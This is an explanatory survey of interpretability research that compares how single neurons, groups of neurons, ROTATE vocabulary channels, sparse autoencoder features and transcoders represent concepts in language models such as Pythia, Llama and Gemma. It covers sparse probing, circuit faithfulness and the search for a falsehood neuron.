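A group of neurons identifying a concept that none of its members can identify alone doesn't establish superposition, because each neuron may represent one part of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues call this composition and give the example of living female soccer players. A model could represent this concept with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. Each would be a poor classifier for the whole concept, but a probe on all three would do well.

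A concept can also be a union of narrower ones. Probes for athletes in five sports picked out separate neurons for separate sports. A probe for athletes in general would need several of these neurons, even though each neuron has a fairly clear meaning.

| | Active neurons on a positive example | What else activates them |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition ("social security") | All of them | Many unrelated phrases, mostly different for each neuron |
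| Composition (living female soccer player) | All of them | Each neuron's own component, such as any woman |
| Union (athlete) | Usually one | Other words about that neuron's sport |

Checking which neurons are active together distinguishes a union from superposition, but not composition from superposition. To tell those two apart, someone has to read each neuron's activations on varied text and judge whether they have a common theme.

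The cosines from a weight search can also help explain why no single neuron tracks a concept. Suppose the probe direction for athletes is an equal sum of five sport directions at right angles to each other. A neuron that matches one sport then has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the probe. If the concept is composed of three features instead, the cosine is 1/√3, or 0.58. But a neuron that writes 100 phrase directions equally has a cosine of only 0.1 with each, which is below the 0.11 that chance could produce among the neurons of Pythia 1B. Several moderate matches with recognisable meanings therefore suggest composition or a union, while we would expect heavy superposition to produce no matches above chance. This is only a rough guide because real directions overlap.

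Whether a single neuron tracks a concept can depend on the size of the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons tracked some facts about people only in the larger Pythia models. In other cases, one broad neuron may split into several specific ones as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though that model represents the concept in finer detail.

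### The search for a falsehood neuron

Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood using CounterFact, a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements. Sparse probes did poorly. Accuracy kept improving as they allowed more neurons and reached 90% in the best layer only at about k = 1,024. That is half of a layer in Pythia 70M and a sixteenth of one in Pythia 6.9B. (They don't say which model this result comes from.)

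They suggest that the probe detected a pattern of confusion after an unexpected completion rather than falsehood. This seems plausible, because "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is surprising as well as false. Testing the probe on true but surprising statements could help distinguish surprise from falsehood.

The figure of 1,024 may be an artifact of the prefilter, which kept exactly 1,024 neurons per layer. If the falsehood experiment used that prefilter, the probe had no more neurons available, and accuracy might have kept rising with more.

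The result also doesn't rule out truth neurons in other models or tasks. Ahmad and colleagues found a single neuron in Llama-3-8B with a large effect on whether the model called a statement true or false. Their models had to give a verdict, whereas a model that only reads a false sentence may not need to summarise its truth value in one neuron.

Similarly, dense probes for prefixes and suffixes were accurate, but sparse ones were not. Gurnee and colleagues give a simpler explanation here, which is that a prefix is a property of a single token, so the token's embedding already contains the information and no MLP neuron has to compute it. In such cases, looking for a better combination of neurons is probably a waste of time.

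### Comparing neurons with random combinations

If it often takes several neurons to represent a concept, individual neurons might track concepts no better than any other set of directions. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the neuron activations in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B by a random square matrix, which made each new coordinate a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. For each compound word, they selected the 100 coordinates with the largest difference in means, trained a k = 1 probe on each, and kept the 50 best. They repeated the procedure with the real neurons. The results for the random coordinates were averaged over five matrices.

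Random mixtures are a useful baseline because comparing real neurons with them measures how far the signal is concentrated in a few neurons. Suppose the 8,192 neurons in a layer have independent noise of equal size, and only one of them shifts when the phrase appears, by 4 standard deviations. A typical random mixture shifts by only 4/√8,192, or 0.04 standard deviations, and the best of 8,192 mixtures shifts by about 0.18. If every neuron shifts by 0.04 instead, the best random mixture still reaches about 0.18, but it now beats every real neuron.

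The best real neurons beat the best random mixtures. Usually one to five neurons stood out for each compound word, although the rest of the top 50 also scored well. On real neurons too, the loss generally fell steadily as k increased, then stopped improving at a fairly clear point, which may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the phrase.

Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates the advantage of real neurons. The probes only had to distinguish each phrase from others that shared one of its words, and probes on random mixtures could use other differences in context. The test covered only compound words in early layers, so it doesn't show that real neurons have an advantage for every concept. Still, the result makes it reasonable to look for a small group of neurons when no single neuron tracks a concept.

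### Finding a group of neurons from the model's output

One way to find such a group is to start from an answer that depends on the concept. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which the model should continue with "does" and not "do". They call the resulting group a circuit. Their procedure was as follows:

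1. Collect 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Score the output by subtracting the wrong verb's score from the right one's.
3. Estimate each neuron's effect on this score from a gradient, as in attribution patching.
4. Keep the k neurons with the highest estimates, fix all the others at their average activations, and measure the score on 40 new pairs.

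The gradient comes from RelP, which holds some of the model's nonlinear parts constant during the backward pass. For example, Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that number as fixed. When the model multiplies two signals, as in a gated neuron, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice.

If m is the average score, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

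If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8 and the fully ablated model scores 0, faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also tried ablating only the circuit. They call the same ratio completeness in this case, and it is 0 for a perfect circuit.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. They concluded that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, because circuits made of those features were no smaller for the same faithfulness.

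They then asked the fine-tuned model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They could change the model's top answer by multiplying the activations of any group except "state" by a constant. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron from "say a capital" could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

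The neurons didn't always match their group's name. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand for their clear descriptions, so the sample doesn't represent the whole circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A small circuit also doesn't imply that each of its neurons tracks only one concept. On a set of short sentences about athletes and managers, a neuron that tracks plural subjects and also responds to German poetry would behave exactly like one that tracks only plural subjects.

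To use this method for latitude, a researcher could ask the model which of two cities is further north, score the difference between the two answers, and then check which neurons in the circuit track latitude across many places.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

Another option is to look for the concept inside polysemantic neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, which does this using only the model's weights.

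ROTATE relies on kurtosis, the average fourth power of a set of numbers after they have been standardised. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values dominate the set, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A direction that gives a score of 1 to one token in 1,000 and 0 to the rest has a kurtosis of 998. If ten such directions with different tokens are added, one token in 100 has a score of 1 and the kurtosis falls to 98. High kurtosis may therefore be a sign that a direction promotes a single concept. Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on neurons that earlier researchers had identified as promoting one concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

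For a neuron's weight vector w, the method works like this:

1. Reflect w in a randomly chosen mirror plane to get a new vector v of the same length.
2. Multiply v by the language-model head, which gives a score for every token, and calculate the kurtosis of these scores.
3. Adjust the mirror plane by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w). The cosine keeps v close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance between the two goals.
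4. Exclude the tokens with the most extreme scores and start again, so that the next run finds a different direction.

A single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so the method can reach every direction by adjusting only as many numbers as the stream has dimensions. Fifty runs per vector gave 50 directions, which the researchers call vocabulary channels. Together, these channels reconstructed the original weights with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

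They tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each channel and then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. The neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts for 46–71% of channels, depending on the layer. When they instead described each neuron with the sparse autoencoder features closest to its weights, the figure was 33–49%, but those autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. The channel descriptions came partly from text that activates the channels, so the evaluation needed data even though the search didn't.

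Avrahamy and colleagues also removed one channel at a time from a neuron's gate vector w. This brought the neuron's activation close to zero on examples assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on others. Part of this result follows from the test's design, because removing a channel v of length 1 changes the dot product of w with a stream vector x by −(w · v)(v · x), and they had assigned each example to the channel with the largest v · x. Their test of output vectors is more convincing. They had the model turn each vector into words, and removing a channel reduced the frequency of its own words by 87–90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised it by 14–24% on average.

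A researcher could compare a probe direction with these channels instead of with whole neurons. A neuron for tropical climates, Portuguese verbs and volcanoes might match a climate probe only weakly, while one of its channels matches it closely. Nobody appears to have tried this. The search would test about 150 directions per neuron, so it would need a new baseline from probes trained on shuffled labels.

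ROTATE works best where a model's weights line up with its vocabulary, mostly in the middle and later layers. It can separate directions for words such as "north" and "Arctic", but there is no obvious reason why a direction for latitude as a continuous quantity should have high kurtosis.

### Probing learned features

Researchers can also look for a single sparse autoencoder feature, instead of a neuron, that tracks the concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether these features make better probes. They ran Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and passed the activations at the last token through an autoencoder. To do sparse probing on the features, they kept the k features with the largest difference in means between the two classes and trained a logistic regression with a lasso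 penalty on them. They mainly used k = 16 and k = 128, with autoencoders of up to a million features.

For comparison, they trained five kinds of ordinary probe on the raw activations. They then imitated a researcher who tries every method on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. When the feature probes were among the options, this researcher chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

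Kantamneni and colleagues had expected features to help more when data was poor. They tested small training sets (as few as two examples), unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and found no meaningful improvement on average. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, the feature probes often did worse than logistic regression.

These results are evidence against using features to improve a probe's accuracy. They are less informative about using features to find out what a probe has picked up, which is closer to the purpose of a neuron search. A feature probe gives a list of features that a person can read. In a task about the phrase "living room", one of the top eight features responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by relevance, and keeping only the most relevant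 one slightly improved performance on the changed test data. But Kantamneni and colleagues could usually get similar insights from ordinary probes.

Representing a concept may also take more than one feature. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) derived conditions under which one unit of a sparse autoencoder can represent a concept, and conditions under which several are needed. Their theory covers feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides a concept into narrower features, and feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on cases that a more specific one already covers. For instance, a feature for athletes might be inactive on footballers because they have their own feature. Even after switching from neurons to features, tracking a concept can therefore require a union of several units.

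### Neurons or learned features

A major argument for learned features is that they are easier to interpret than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, compared 100 random autoencoder features with 100 random neurons. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, and their activations were more specific to what they seemed to represent. In a manual check of 50 of each, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

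This is strong evidence about typical neurons, but someone searching for a concept looks for the best-matching neuron, which may be much clearer than the average one.

Arora and colleagues argue for trying neurons first. Neurons are part of the model, so they reproduce its calculations exactly, while learned features leave some error unexplained. Neurons also require no extra training and are available at every checkpoint.

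Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features learned by transcoders, which imitate MLP layers, closely match single neurons. They studied 13 transcoders and called a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write vectors both had a cosine above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. In later layers, neuron features typically accounted for around half of all feature activations. In the Gemma family, this share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. In early layers, the share was often close to zero, which fits the evidence that there is more superposition in early neurons.

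Neuron features were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, over 90% of neuron features had a close match in another run, and most of the features with a match were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million, however, about 11,500 non-neuron features also recurred, slightly more than the number of neuron features that did. These are only about 1% of the dictionary, but they suggest that transcoders also find some stable structure that doesn't belong to single neurons.

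Shabalin and Piotrowski next kept only the most active neurons in an MLP layer, usually about 50 per token, and used a trained linear map to adjust the output. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when a transcoder replaced the layer. Transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately, so some of what they capture may matter little to the model's predictions. But part of the neurons' advantage could come from the map, because it was trained to match the original predictions, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct the layer's output.

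Learned features have a clear advantage over neurons for phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases and scored each probe by the probability that a passage with the phrase ranks above one without it. The neurons averaged 0.988. But when the researchers read the passage that most strongly activated each selected unit, the transcoder feature was responding to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. As with "social security", polysemantic neurons had passed a narrow test.

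Newer architectures may narrow this gap. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many groups of neurons and uses only a few groups for each token, so the model can have far more neurons without using more compute per token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the selected neuron responded to the right phrase in 20.1% of cases.

At their highest activations, neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but across their full range of activations they were noticeably harder to interpret. A neuron can therefore detect a concept well when it is strongly active but measure it poorly otherwise, which is a particular drawback for a quantity such as latitude.

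Neurons seem a sensible place to start in the later layers, or when the aim is to explain a particular output. Learned features seem better for specific phrases and for early layers. For geography, the better choice is unclear. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons separated different kinds of geographic information better than autoencoder features did, but that is only one comparison.
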